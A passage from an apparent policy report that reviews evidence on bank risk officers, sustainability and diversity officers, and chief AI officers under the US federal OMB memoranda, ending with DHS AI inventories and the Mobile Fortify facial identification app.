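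*Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2023), a summary from Drexel University's LeBow College of Business, gives two possible reasons for the lack of effect. Other parts of risk management may matter more than the committee and the officer, or the banks that stood to benefit may already have had both. The second possibility seriously limits what the experiment can show. By 2010, 19 of the 23 largest banks in the comparison had a chief risk officer, and the four that had come through a severe financial crisis without one may have been the banks that needed one least.

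### Committees by choice and by law

Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, study boards instead of officers, but they address the same worry about disengagement. One drawback they identify is that directors who are not on the risk committee may stop paying attention to risk. They therefore expect a committee to be worth having only at large, complex banks whose risks do not show up well in ordinary accounts, or at banks with little capital to absorb a mistake.

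The data cover large banks from 2003 to 2018. Banks that adopted a committee in or after 2010, when the law was pending or in force, did not become less risky. Banks that had chosen to adopt one earlier had lower tail risk afterwards, although their shares were more volatile from day to day. Where these voluntary committees had more members with risk expertise, the banks also had fewer bad loans and earned better returns for the risk they took. The voluntary adopters had decided they needed a committee, so they may have been making other improvements at the same time.

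Evidence from the crisis years gives less support to risk committees. Of the 61 banks in the sample that were above $10 billion in 2006, 24 already had a risk committee, and they had no less risk and no better share returns in 2007 and 2008 than the rest. In an earlier study cited by Balasubramanyan and colleagues, Hines and Peters followed financial firms that voluntarily formed risk committees between 1994 and 2008 and concluded that the effect was largely symbolic.

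Stulz and colleagues also interviewed the chairs of risk committees and concluded that the committees actively monitored management rather than merely approving its proposals. This conclusion calls for some caution because the chairs were describing their own work. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5, they rated how often they disagreed with management over risk policy at 1.7 on average. That could reflect good preparation before meetings or a habit of going along with management. They also said that regulatory matters took up about half of their meeting time, which left less for their own questions. A law requiring an AI developer to have a risk officer could likewise fill much of the officer's week with paperwork.

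### Presence, power and aims

One way to reconcile these findings is that appointing a risk chief makes little difference unless the bank also gives that officer power. The Dodd-Frank studies, which mostly measure whether a bank had the post, find no benefit, while Ellul and Yerramilli find one when they measure the officer's standing. A 2012 study by Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, as summarised by Balasubramanyan and colleagues, also supports this. It found that banks whose risk chief reported to the board of directors had higher share returns in 2007 and 2008, while having a risk committee made no difference. However, share returns over two crisis years are a narrow measure of safety, and a board that insists on hearing from the risk chief directly may well be better in other ways.

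The derivatives study does not fit this reading. Pernell says in the Newswise press release that banks made their risk experts executives and gave them "a lot more power". If power were enough, those banks should have bought fewer dangerous derivatives, but they did not. A powerful officer who wants to maximise risk-adjusted returns can do more damage than a weak one with the same aim, so the effect of power depends on the officer's aims.

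The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Both cover large American banks over almost the same years, and Ellul and Yerramilli also found that banks with bigger derivatives businesses had stronger risk management. They infer that banks with riskier activities build stronger controls, whereas Pernell, Jung and Dobbin argue that chief risk officers encouraged the use of derivatives. The researchers may be explaining the same pattern in opposite ways. A bank can also hold more derivatives and still lose less on its worst days. In Ellul and Yerramilli's data, banks that traded more derivatives had very slightly lower tail risk, though the difference was too small to matter in practice.

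The Dodd-Frank experiment is a poor test of whether a chief risk officer's power matters. The rules required the new officers to report to the chief executive and the risk committee, which would give them considerable formal standing. Balasubramanyan and colleagues could not tell from company filings whether this happened, so they counted anyone whose title contained the word "risk". The lack of benefit supports the idea that power matters if the four new officers were figureheads, but is evidence against it if they had real influence. Four banks would be too few to settle the question even if the reporting lines were known.

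None of these studies records which decisions the risk officer had the right to make or block. Rank, pay and access to the board suggest that colleagues took the officer seriously, but they do not show whether the officer could stop a trade that a trading desk wanted to make. An AI company could score well on an index like Ellul and Yerramilli's by giving its risk officer a seat on the executive team and an executive's salary, and still launch a model over the officer's objection.

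Fieldwork inside banks gives a better picture of how risk staff gain influence. Mikes (2011), in *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count*, studied two banks in depth, under the pseudonyms Fraser Bank and Goethebank, and interviewed risk staff at five others. At Fraser Bank, the risk department kept measuring new kinds of risk and combined the measurements into figures that managers used to judge performance. At Goethebank, the risk staff trusted numbers only up to a point and relied more on experience and on describing possible futures to top management.

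Fraser Bank's approach was better at creating a separate group of experts with a recognised territory, but those experts had little to contribute on strategic dangers that nobody could measure. Goethebank's risk staff left the boundary between themselves and the business blurred because that made it easier to influence decisions. The ambiguous test result in the launch example is also a danger that is hard to measure. A risk officer who works closely with the product team may influence the team more than one who sends a score from another floor. But that closeness could also make the officer reluctant to hold the launch for ten days, and the second opinion would then be less independent of the first.

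In the bank studies, legal requirements to have a risk officer or committee have not made banks measurably safer, although the evidence for this is much stronger for committees than for officers. Banks whose risk officers have higher rank and pay have modestly smaller losses, but part of that link probably reflects careful banks choosing powerful officers. It is plausible that other managers relax once a chief risk officer arrives, but these studies provide no direct evidence of it. The derivatives study suggests that AI developers should pay close attention to how they reward their risk officers. An officer whose bonus grows with the number of successful launches has much the same incentive as a bank risk officer who maximises risk-adjusted returns.

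### Failures with and without a risk chief

Individual disasters are weaker evidence, because it is easy to find one for either side. Mikes notes that Merrill Lynch, a casualty of the 2007–2009 crisis, had no chief risk officer. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) recounts that JPMorgan Chase had both a chief risk officer and a board risk committee in 2012, when a trading strategy at its chief investment office in London lost $6 billion. The bank's chairman and chief executive, Jamie Dimon, still had to explain the loss publicly to the Senate Banking Committee.

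Silicon Valley Bank is the best-known recent case of a bank operating without a chief risk officer. The bank had $212 billion of assets and lacked one for much of 2022, according to the trade publication Banking Dive. Interest rates rose that year, which reduced the value of the bank's securities. A large proportion of its deposits was uninsured, so customers had strong reason to withdraw their money quickly once they began to doubt the bank. They did so in March 2023, and the bank failed.

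Silicon Valley Bank's assets were more than four times the $50 billion threshold above which a bank had to have a chief risk officer, yet it went a long time without one. It is much harder to say whether the vacancy caused the bank to fail, because that depends on when the bank bought the securities and on what a chief risk officer could have made it do in 2022. An officer in the post that year might have pressed the bank to sell securities at a loss or to protect itself against further rises in interest rates. The chief executive could still have refused, and the JPMorgan case shows that a bank with a full set of risk posts can miss a large loss.

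Under the three lines scheme, responsibility for the securities stayed with the executives who had chosen them. Leaving a risk post vacant can be worse in one respect than abolishing it. A company that abolishes the post has to decide, at least on paper, who will do the work, whereas during a vacancy colleagues may leave the officer's harder decisions for the expected successor. Britain's rules address part of this problem by requiring banks to name the senior managers responsible for each area.

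A vacancy in the chief risk officer's post also weakens the board. When Stulz and colleagues asked risk committee chairs who their main contact at the bank was, every chair who answered named the chief risk officer. One thought that no chief risk officer at a big institution could stay in the job after losing the committee's trust, which gives the officer a strong reason to report bad news early. If Silicon Valley Bank's risk committee worked the same way, for much of 2022 it lacked its usual source of information and had to depend on a stand-in or on the executives whose decisions it was supposed to question.

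## Chief sustainability and diversity officers

Chief sustainability officers oversee a company's effects on society and the environment, and chief diversity officers oversee its efforts to hire and promote women and minorities. Both posts spread quickly while investors, customers and staff wanted them. American companies have since cut many diversity jobs as political pressure against them grew. If the posts were symbolic, neither creating nor cutting them should have much effect on how companies behave.

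Fu, Tang and Chen (2020), in *Chief sustainability officers and corporate social (Ir)responsibility*, date the first chief sustainability officer to 2004, when the chemicals company DuPont appointed Linda Fisher. Hatsios (2023), in *Chief Sustainability Officers*, cites the recruiter Weinreb Group's counts of 29 such officers at listed companies in 2011, 95 in 2021 and 183 in 2023. The consultancy PwC, evidently using a broader definition, counted 394 appointments in 2020 and 2021, nearly as many as the 414 in the previous eight years, according to GreenBiz's *CSOs and their evolving purpose and impact*.

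Some of this growth was imitation. *Out of character* (2021), a study of Fortune 500 companies, found that other companies were more likely to create an executive post for social responsibility after a conservative chief executive had done so. Perhaps they took it as a sign that the post had practical value, because it was unexpected from a conservative. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Catch Up with the Good and Stay Away from the Bad* that chief executives appoint sustainability officers in response to competitors' good conduct as well as their misconduct. But companies also copy things that work, so imitation alone doesn't make a post symbolic.

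The officers' formal authority is modest. In INSEAD Knowledge's *How to Make the Most of a Chief Sustainability Officer*, Chen, one of the researchers behind the 2020 study, describes their main job as monitoring the company, identifying areas of concern and suggesting improvements. This role is advisory and carries no right to make decisions. About a third of the officers in Weinreb Group's *2023 Chief Sustainability Officer Report* reported directly to the chief executive, the same share as in 2011. One person Hatsios interviewed thought the reporting line mattered little as long as top executives supported the work, which also means the officer can do little without that support.

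### Good conduct and misconduct

Fu, Tang and Chen studied 442 large American companies between 2005 and 2014, using ratings of their treatment of communities, employees and the environment, among other areas. They scored responsible and irresponsible activities separately, because a company can cut its carbon emissions and sell unsafe products in the same year. Companies with a sustainability officer scored 1.342 units higher on responsible activities and 3.338 units lower on irresponsible ones.

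Their explanation is that executives have limited attention, and the officer directs more of it to social issues. Bad conduct gets most of that attention because the public condemns a polluted river more strongly than it praises generous sick leave. The larger effect on misconduct is encouraging for an AI risk officer, whose job is mainly to prevent harm. However, both effects are measured in points on a rating scale, so the gap between them is meaningful only if a point of good conduct is comparable to a point of bad conduct.

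The effect of having a board committee on sustainability is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, the officer's effects were stronger where a committee existed. But in the INSEAD article, Chen writes that the committee strengthened the officer's effect on misconduct and weakened the effect on good conduct. He suggests that the officer and the directors agree about what counts as harm but may disagree about what counts as doing good, and may compete for money and support.

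Peters, Romi and Sanchez (2019) were less favourable, concluding in *The Influence of Corporate Sustainability Officers on Performance* that the post may be more symbolic than substantive. They followed 419 companies in the S&P 500 from 2002 to 2008, during which 79 sustainability officers were appointed. They measured conduct by the number of "concerns" that the rating firm KLD had listed about a company, which averaged 2.4. Companies that appointed an officer did slightly worse than the others afterwards, by 0.16 of a concern after one year and 0.12 after two, but both differences could easily be due to chance. There was also no significant change after three or four years.

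The results varied with the company's earlier record. Companies that already had a good record began to improve about three years after appointing an officer. Those with a poor record did not improve, and they got worse at first if the officer had no background in the subject. This would make sense if an officer needs an existing staff and supportive colleagues to be effective. But splitting the 79 appointments by the company's record and the officer's expertise leaves an average of only about 20 in each group. The test of expertise was also loose, since a past directorship at a charity such as the Red Cross was enough to pass it.

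The two studies may disagree because they measured different things. Peters and colleagues looked at changes after a first appointment, while Fu and colleagues looked at whether a company had an officer, over a later and longer period. Officers may need more than four years to have an effect, or companies with better conduct may be more likely to keep them. The ratings may also be misleading. Peters and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Robert Strand that companies with a sustainability executive were more likely to appear in the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, and they infer that the index's administrators give companies credit for having the post. If so, a better rating is poor evidence that the officer achieved anything.

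Fu, Tang and Chen found that investors valued companies more highly a year after the companies appointed an officer. This finding also doesn't show whether the officers improved the business or only reassured investors.

### Toxic emissions

It is harder to reduce pollution by appointing an officer. Kanashiro and Rivera (2019), as described by Peters and colleagues, used data for 2006 to 2011 to study 123 companies that had to report their toxic emissions to the US Environmental Protection Agency. They expected companies with a sustainability officer to pollute less, but found that they polluted more. Among companies that faced strict environmental regulation, however, those with an officer had lower emissions. Kanashiro and Rivera suggest that enforcement makes companies monitor their pollution and answer for it. An officer has a stronger argument for cutting pollution when they can warn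 colleagues about a fine than when they can only appeal to the company's values.

Sustainability officers probably did not make factories dirtier. A company with a serious pollution problem has more reason to appoint one, which would make the post look harmful even if it did some good. Kanashiro and Rivera tried to correct for this by matching companies that had an officer with similar companies that did not. Matching accounts only for differences that researchers can observe, and a company may know about an approaching scandal long before it appears in any data.

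Selection can also make the post look more effective than it is. A chief executive who already intends to clean up the factories may appoint an officer to help, and the officer then gets credit for a decision made before the appointment. Strand's later study of 46 of the world's largest corporations found both kinds of appointment, some made after a crisis had damaged the company's legitimacy and others made to pursue opportunities the company might otherwise have missed.

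Peters and colleagues tried to remove this bias by estimating how likely each company was to appoint an officer and including that estimate in the main analysis. Older companies and those with foreign operations were more likely to appoint one. Companies with more past concerns were not significantly more likely to, which gives little support to the idea that troubled firms dominate the sample. The correction is weak, though, because it works properly only if it includes a factor that affects the appointment but does not otherwise affect conduct, and Peters and colleagues acknowledge that they had no clear candidate.

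In *Can environmental governance lower toxic emissions?*, Kanashiro (2020) examined two alternatives to a chief sustainability officer among S&P 500 companies in the same years. Companies that tied managers' pay to environmental results had lower emissions, as did companies with an environmental committee on the board, and the two worked better together. Selection could also explain part of this. Still, paying factory managers for environmental results gives them a personal stake in those results, whereas appointing an officer may leave their incentives unchanged.

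### Assigning responsibility for diversity

The strongest evidence for giving someone a dedicated job comes from research on diversity. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, combined annual federal data on the staff of 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 with interviews about when each workplace introduced its diversity programmes. They compared each workplace before and after a programme began, allowing for national trends and changes in the workplace's size, workforce and legal situation.

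The table gives the estimated change in the odds that a manager belongs to each group. The odds are the number of managers in the group divided by the number outside it.

| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | No clear change | +4% |
| Mentoring | No clear change | +24% | No clear change |
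| Networking | +8% | No clear change | −9% |
| Diversity training | No clear change | −7% | No clear change |
| Rating managers on diversity | +6% | No clear change | −8% |

Committees and full-time staff were the only programmes that helped all three groups. The gains were small in absolute terms, because few managers were Black or female to begin with. At the average workplace that appointed diversity staff, white women rose from 15.7% of managers to 17.1%, Black women from 1.4% to 1.6%, and Black men from 2.1% to 2.4%. These figures cover everyone above first-line supervisor, so they don't show whether anyone reached the top jobs.

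Kalev and colleagues draw on the sociologist Max Weber's argument that executives should appoint specialists to pursue specialised goals. When diversity is everyone's responsibility but nobody's main one, line managers neglect it while pursuing production and financial targets. Snibbe (2007) reports Kalev's example of a law firm with few women. A committee or staff member responsible for diversity would probably notice that senior lawyers overlook women when they hand out the best cases, and could alert the firm's leaders and help them set goals. They would also notice if the firm's diversity training wasn't working. In the data, training, mentoring and the other programmes tended to work better at workplaces that had also made someone responsible for diversity.

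Frank Dobbin also co-wrote the study of bank derivatives, in which appointing a risk chief seemed to increase risk. The officers' aims may explain why the results differed. Diversity staff were trying to improve what the researchers measured, while many bank risk chiefs were trying to raise returns. Line managers may have made less effort themselves in both cases, but at the 708 workplaces in the diversity study, any such effect was too small to cancel out the specialists' work.

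Selection is less of a problem here than in the sustainability studies, partly because each workplace is compared with itself over time. Kalev and colleagues also looked for changes two and three years before each programme began, in case a lawsuit or bad publicity had prompted both the programme and the hiring. Neither this check nor restricting the comparison to employers that adopted a given programme at some point changed the results much. As in the bank studies, a sudden change in leaders' attitudes could still explain both the appointment and the improvement.

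Outside enforcement also helped, as it did with pollution. After a federal compliance review, the odds rose by about 8% for white women and for Black men. Holding a federal contract, which obliges an employer to follow affirmative action rules, brought no such gains by itself. Diversity staff made less difference at workplaces with federal contracts, where they raised the odds for Black women and men by 8% and 10%, compared with about 23% and 27% at workplaces without them. Federal contractors usually had to put a manager in charge of compliance anyway, so another specialist may have had less to add.

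### University diversity chiefs

Bradley, Garven and colleagues studied the effect of the more senior post in *The Impact of Chief Diversity Officers on Diverse Faculty Hiring*. They compared the dates when large American universities first hired a chief diversity officer with hiring records from 2001 to 2016. The share of new hires from underrepresented racial and ethnic groups was already growing. Bradley and colleagues found no significant evidence that a chief diversity officer changed that growth, whether among new faculty, professors hired with tenure or administrators. They published a journal version in 2022, with data up to 2019.

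The most likely reason for the difference from the workplace study is who makes the decision. University departments usually choose their own professors, and a chief diversity officer in central administration can advise them but rarely overrule them. Kalev and colleagues use academic departments as an example of people ignoring formal policy in daily practice, since departments advertise jobs openly but their heads still ask friends for names. At a private workplace, the specialist may be much closer to the managers who decide on promotions, and those managers work within a single chain of command. If so, an officer's seniority matters less than how close they are to the decision. An AI risk officer with a senior title but no part in launch meetings would be in much the same position as the university officer.

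Other reasons could also explain the result. A university can hire only people with the right doctorates, a pool that changes slowly, while a company can promote people it already employs. Some universities probably had lower-ranking diversity staff before they created the senior post, so the appointment may have changed less than the title suggests. HR Dive notes that university diversity officers also work to reduce departures and improve the working environment, which hiring figures don't capture. Failing to find a significant effect also does not prove that there was none. The results are compatible with symbolic adoption, but also with an officer who does useful work without the power to change hiring.

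### The cuts since 2023

Companies were already cutting back on diversity posts by March 2023, when SHRM's *Why Are DEI Roles Disappearing?* described jobs in diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as becoming scarce after record gains. They cut back faster when President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and told federal agencies to target private companies' DEI programmes.

HR Dive reports that the workforce data firm Revelio Labs found about 6,000 DEI roles at Russell 3000 companies at the start of 2017, a little more than 13,000 in July 2022 and just under 11,000 in 2025. Employers cut about a sixth of the jobs from 2022 to 2025 but still had far more than in 2017. OPB's *Corporate America's retreat from DEI has cut thousands of jobs* (2025) cites Revelio's finding that American employers as a whole had eliminated more than 2,600 DEI jobs, or about 13%, since early 2023. These counts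 include junior staff, so they don't show how many chief diversity officers lost their posts.

Renaming jobs makes the figures harder to interpret. The 2,600 jobs all had words such as "diversity" or "DEI" in the title or description. If a company renames its diversity manager "head of workplace culture" and rewrites the job description, the job may disappear from the count while the same person does the same work. The count would also miss a company that kept the title but took away the budget.

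Comparable figures for sustainability officers are scarcer, and the Weinreb counts end in 2023. But companies were removing these posts long before the recent backlash. Strand's 2014 study found that many of the companies he examined had removed the sustainability post from their top management team soon after creating it.

Removing a post doesn't show that it was symbolic, because a company that needs a regulator's approval has reason to give up even an effective one. In May 2025, while seeking approval from the Federal Communications Commission for a $20 billion merger, Verizon promised that its human resources department would no longer have any team or individual role focused on DEI.

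### Who took over the work

Strand gives the most hopeful account of what happens after the post leaves the top team. He found that some sustainability executives had set up formal procedures and performance targets that could keep the work going, which is a benign form of absorption. He does not show how often such arrangements outlast the officer, or whether conduct stays as good when they do.

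The best available evidence on the diversity posts is where the people who held them went. Revelio Labs' *The Rise and Fall of DEI in Corporate America* reports that 55% of those who left DEI roles took other kinds of work at a new employer, and 38% took a different job with the same employer. HR Dive reports that only 7% continued in DEI work. Revelio argues that this is reassuring because companies are not losing the expertise. But a former diversity manager who now runs recruitment may know exactly which departments overlook women and have no duty to raise it. Neither set of figures identifies an executive who took over that duty. Verizon's promise would still allow a line executive to add the work to other responsibilities, but it rules out full-time diversity staff in human resources. Kalev and colleagues found that appointing such staff was one of the three most effective measures,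 along with committees and affirmative action plans.

Companies have also withdrawn some of their public commitments to diversity. Fortune's *Almost all top U.S. companies had board diversity rules* (2026) reports that most leading companies have now dropped diversity from their criteria for choosing directors. Fox Business' *DEI disclosure participation plummets among major companies as corporate pullback continues* reports that the number of Fortune 500 companies submitting their policies to the Human Rights Campaign Foundation's index fell from 377 to 131. Where a company closes the post, drops the criteria and stops submitting its policies, the duties seem more likely to have lapsed than to have passed to someone else.

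Whether outcomes have worsened is still unknown. The study by Kalev and colleagues offers little evidence on this, because the workplaces in it rarely ended a programme once they had started it. Companies now publish less of the information that would answer the question. The share of S&P 500 companies disclosing how many of their managers are women fell from 71.2% in 2024 to 55.1% in 2025, according to Conference Board figures in HR Dive. *DEI in Transition* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) says that companies typically take such numbers from their own personnel systems or from the annual reports they file with the federal government, which Kalev and colleagues also used. If the government keeps collecting those reports and gives researchers access, a later study could compare employers that cut their diversity staff with employers that kept them.

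## Chief digital officers and chief AI officers

Political pressure ended many diversity posts, but companies have also created executive posts expecting to close them later. The best-known example is the chief digital officer, who leads a company's move to digital products and ways of working. *Chief digital officers: the state of the art and the road ahead*, a review of the research, notes that some practitioners consider the post critical while others predict that it will disappear. Organisations that use AI now appoint chief AI officers, whose job is also to spread a new technology. Many of them also control its risks, a duty that may be harder to hand over.

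### A post expected to end

*Chief digital officers* (Kunisch, Menz and Langan, 2020) examined how the post emerged, how it varied and when companies created it. About 5% of the American companies in the study had a chief digital officer, according to Aarhus University's *Meet your 'new' digital boss*. Four of the 13 largest Danish companies had employed a chief digital officer or a vice-president for digital within the previous five years, but that count is broader and covers only very large companies. Kunisch and colleagues concluded that no simple theory would explain the post. Digital technology spread far beyond 5% of companies, so most companies that adopted it must have managed the change through existing executives.

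*Chief digital officers* (Firk, Hanelt and colleagues, 2021) examines when companies have the post and treats it as a way to centralise digital transformation. Spencer Stuart, an executive search firm, says that where business units run their own affairs, a chief with a company-wide job can make sure that someone considers an issue for the whole company. Reporting to the chief executive also gives the issue more visibility. Macy's, for instance, created a chief omnichannel officer to make shopping consistent across its stores, website and mobile services.

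Spencer Stuart also argues for closing such posts. The chief executive may dissolve the role once the business has learned to do the work, which means the holder has succeeded. Dave West, chief executive of Big Heart Pet Brands, hired a vice-president to replace processes designed for a more seasonal business and expected that person to make the job unnecessary. At Kraft Foods, Jim Kilts created a temporary chief quality officer with a place on the executive committee, because he thought quality would get less respect if the post were lower in the company.

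These examples show what the chief executives intended, but not whether the work continued after the posts closed. Similarly, counts of companies with a chief digital officer don't show how long the officers stayed, whether digital sales grew faster or who took over the duties. Absorption may well have succeeded in many companies, but the argument for it rests more on plausibility than on measured results.

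Handing a chief digital officer's duties to other executives is most plausible when those executives have their own reasons to carry them out. A sales chief, for example, wants the website to work with or without a digital chief. Several technology executives are also available to take over. Deloitte found that 27% of the technology executives in Fortune 500 top teams already had a dual title, and a recruiter it interviewed thought companies might put their technology posts under one chief.

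Spencer Stuart makes an exception for posts that exist to provide a company-wide view, because a company always needs one. An AI risk officer's job includes both temporary and permanent work. Once the product team can test whether a model helps people break into computer networks, the officer no longer has to build those tests. But someone outside the team will still have to ask whether an ambiguous result justifies a ten-day delay, because the team will still want to launch next week.

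### Counting chief AI officers

A chief AI officer coordinates an organisation's use of AI. It is hard to say how many companies have one or whom these officers report to, because much of the information comes from surveys by consultancies, which sell advice to the executives they count. People with an interest in the subject are also more likely to reply, and job titles vary between companies, so one company's chief AI officer may do the same job as another's head of data.

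GovCIO Media & Research's *Why Federal Tech Leaders Are Wearing Many Hats* reports that 30% of the chief data officers who responded to a survey by Deloitte and the Data Foundation were also chief AI officers in 2025, but the sample was small. The survey went to 189 people, and 12% of them, or about 23, replied. Even if all of them were chief data officers, the 30% would be about seven people.

The US federal government is a better example because it publishes its rules for the post and lists of the AI systems it uses. President Biden first required agencies to appoint chief AI officers in a 2023 executive order. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but his administration kept the officers and the lists, as Brookings notes. Federal agencies mostly resemble companies that use AI rather than developers that decide whether to release a model. Their equivalent of a launch is starting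 to use a system in decisions about the public.

### The two memoranda

The detailed rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10, gave agencies 60 days to name a chief AI officer. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, replaced it in April 2025.

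Both memoranda make the chief AI officer the senior adviser on AI to the head of the agency and call for someone senior enough to deal regularly with the deputy head, but neither sets a single reporting line. At large agencies, the deputy head chairs an AI governance board, with the chief AI officer as vice-chair.

M-24-10 also required the officer both to promote AI's opportunities, inside the agency and in public, and to oversee compliance with the safeguards and grant exceptions to them. M-25-21 keeps both duties but puts more weight on adoption. The White House (2025) announced that it had redefined the officers as "change agents and AI advocates". *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) also describes the Trump administration as focused on speeding up adoption.

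The safeguards apply to high-impact AI, which M-25-21 defines as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. M-24-10 had two similar categories, one for effects on safety and one for effects on rights. Both memoranda list uses, such as identifying suspects by their faces, that fall into these categories unless someone decides otherwise. Agencies must test a high-impact system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal.

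| Decision | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can waive a safeguard | Chief AI officer only | Chief AI officer only |
| Who can decide that a listed use doesn't meet the definition | Chief AI officer only, after a documented risk assessment | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the chief AI officer in writing |
| When OMB learns of that decision | Within 30 days | On request |
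| Whether pilots are exempt | No general exemption | Yes, if small, short and certified by the chief AI officer |

The power to waive safeguards has hardly changed. To waive one, the officer must assess the particular system and find in writing that the safeguard would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably obstruct critical operations. The officer can't delegate this decision, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary, as far as the law and government policy allow.

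The more important change is who can decide that a listed use isn't high-impact and so needs no waiver. Under M-24-10, a manager who wanted to exempt a system had to persuade the chief AI officer. M-25-21 leaves the decision to an appropriate official without saying which one, so it could be the manager who wants the system. The chief AI officer can still overrule the decision afterwards, but has to notice the problem first.

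M-25-21 also tells agencies to let officials at the "lowest appropriate level" accept the risk of an AI system, and encourages agencies to choose people who answer for the results of the work. This resembles the three lines scheme, in which operating teams own the risk. An independent reviewer must comment on the impact assessment but has no veto, and the person accepting the risk must see those comments and sign the assessment. This could make it much clearer who answers for a system, provided the agency finishes the assessment and someone signs it before use begins.

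### Second posts and turnover

Most of the 17 chief AI officers that FedScoop, a trade publication, identified at US federal agencies in 2025 also had another job. Five were chief information officers, five held senior data posts and three were chief technology officers. Several agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, did not respond when asked who their officer was.

Taka Ariga, who held three such posts at once at the government's personnel office, told GovCIO Media & Research that combining them can speed up decisions and make accountability clearer, but that "while responsibilities multiplied, time did not". Combining posts also creates conflicts of interest, since a chief information officer who has promised to deliver a system by a deadline has a reason to judge its safeguards an unacceptable obstacle as that deadline approaches.

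Turnover has been high since 2025. GovCIO Media & Research's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*, updated on October 19, 2026, covers all 15 cabinet departments. It lists the officer as unknown at four (Energy, Homeland Security, Housing and Justice) and as acting at four others. The other seven have a named officer, although Interior's appears to have changed jobs in February. "Unknown" doesn't necessarily mean vacant. Agencies must tell OMB within 30 days when the officer changes or the post becomes vacant, but the public may not find out who can waive the safeguards.

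The change of president explains some of the departures, but officers appointed since then have also left. The Food and Drug Administration's first chief AI officer arrived in early 2025 and left in June 2026, and the DHS officer served from March 2025 to August 2026. Titles have also become harder to follow because Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which gave some officers a new title for the same job.

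An agency can keep the same chief AI officer and still lack the staff to carry out AI safeguards. The Agriculture Department has had the same chief AI officer since 2023, but an IT official there told FedScoop that staff cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). The officer may remain responsible for overseeing the safeguards after the people who carried them out have gone.

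### What the inventories show

Agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. The DHS inventory is especially revealing because the department uses AI in policing and immigration. In December 2024, just after the deadline in M-24-10, DHS (2024) reported that 24 of its 29 deployed systems affecting safety or rights complied with the safeguards. This is a good result, but DHS assessed its own compliance and had reduced the number of systems in this category. According to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*, DHS first classified 33% of its AI uses as affecting safety or rights, then downgraded several immigration tools, which brought the share to about 20%.

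The next full inventory appeared in January 2026. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 51 high-impact uses and another 46 that fell within a listed category but were judged not high-impact by officials. One of the 46 was a tool from the software company Palantir that helps immigration officers find leads. DHS reasoned that the tool only produces standardised addresses, which are not the principal basis for a decision. That may be correct under the definition, but officers still have to act on the addresses, and a wrong one could send them to the wrong home.

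Officials have similar discretion over hiring tools. M-25-21 lists pre-employment screening as a presumed high-impact use, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, applied that label to a tool that scored applicants' résumés. In August 2026, however, the federal personnel office advised that AI used to help evaluate applicants probably isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Two agencies with similar tools could therefore apply very different safeguards and both defend their choice.

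M-25-21 gave agencies until April 3, 2026 to put the safeguards in place for each high-impact system or stop using it. DHS updated its inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had generally filled in the missing safeguard information, but some other changes made the record less informative. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), another part of DHS, downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted its earlier answers about safeguards. ICE moved a licence plate reader that had been operating since September 2025 back to "pilot", a status that can exempt a system from the safeguards. It also deleted the answers for that tool, which had all been "in-progress".

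Some corrections made the inventory more accurate. The Transportation Security Administration reclassified a screening tool as high-impact and described its safeguards. ICE disclosed that a translation tool used in immigration interviews had been running since June 2025, about a year before the public could have learned of it from the inventory. ICE also retired its résumé tool and a system that scored how likely immigrants were to abscond. The inventory does not show whether the chief AI officer, a line manager or public criticism prompted these decisions.

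Outside reviewers disagree about DHS's record, partly because they ask different questions. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found the required information in the January inventory. But the entries gave little detail about how well the immigration enforcement tools performed. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argue that DHS and ICE have failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards. A complete form is useful evidence that an agency followed a procedure, but weak evidence about whether the system is safe.

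None of this shows whether having a chief AI officer improves compliance. Every agency must have one, so there are no similar agencies without one to compare them with.

### Mobile Fortify from proposal to use

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that ICE agents use to identify people in the street. According to ICE's entry in the DHS *AI Use Case Inventory*, the app is meant to help agents confirm identities in the field, where they have limited information and must consult several separate systems. Biometric Update explains that an agent photographs a person's face or takes their fingerprints, and the app sends the images to CBP databases for matching. ICE is the line organisation here because it wants the app and its agents act on the results.

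The first recorded check was a privacy threshold analysis in February 2025, a short review to decide whether an app needs a full privacy assessment. According to a letter published by the privacy group EPIC (2025), the analysis found that a full assessment was required. Privacy officers at ICE and CBP, who were supposed to challenge the proposal, instead helped it go ahead by deciding that existing documents were sufficient, although none had been written specifically for Mobile Fortify. According to Biometric Update, the analysis also acknowledged that the app collects faces, fingerprints and locations without notice or consent.

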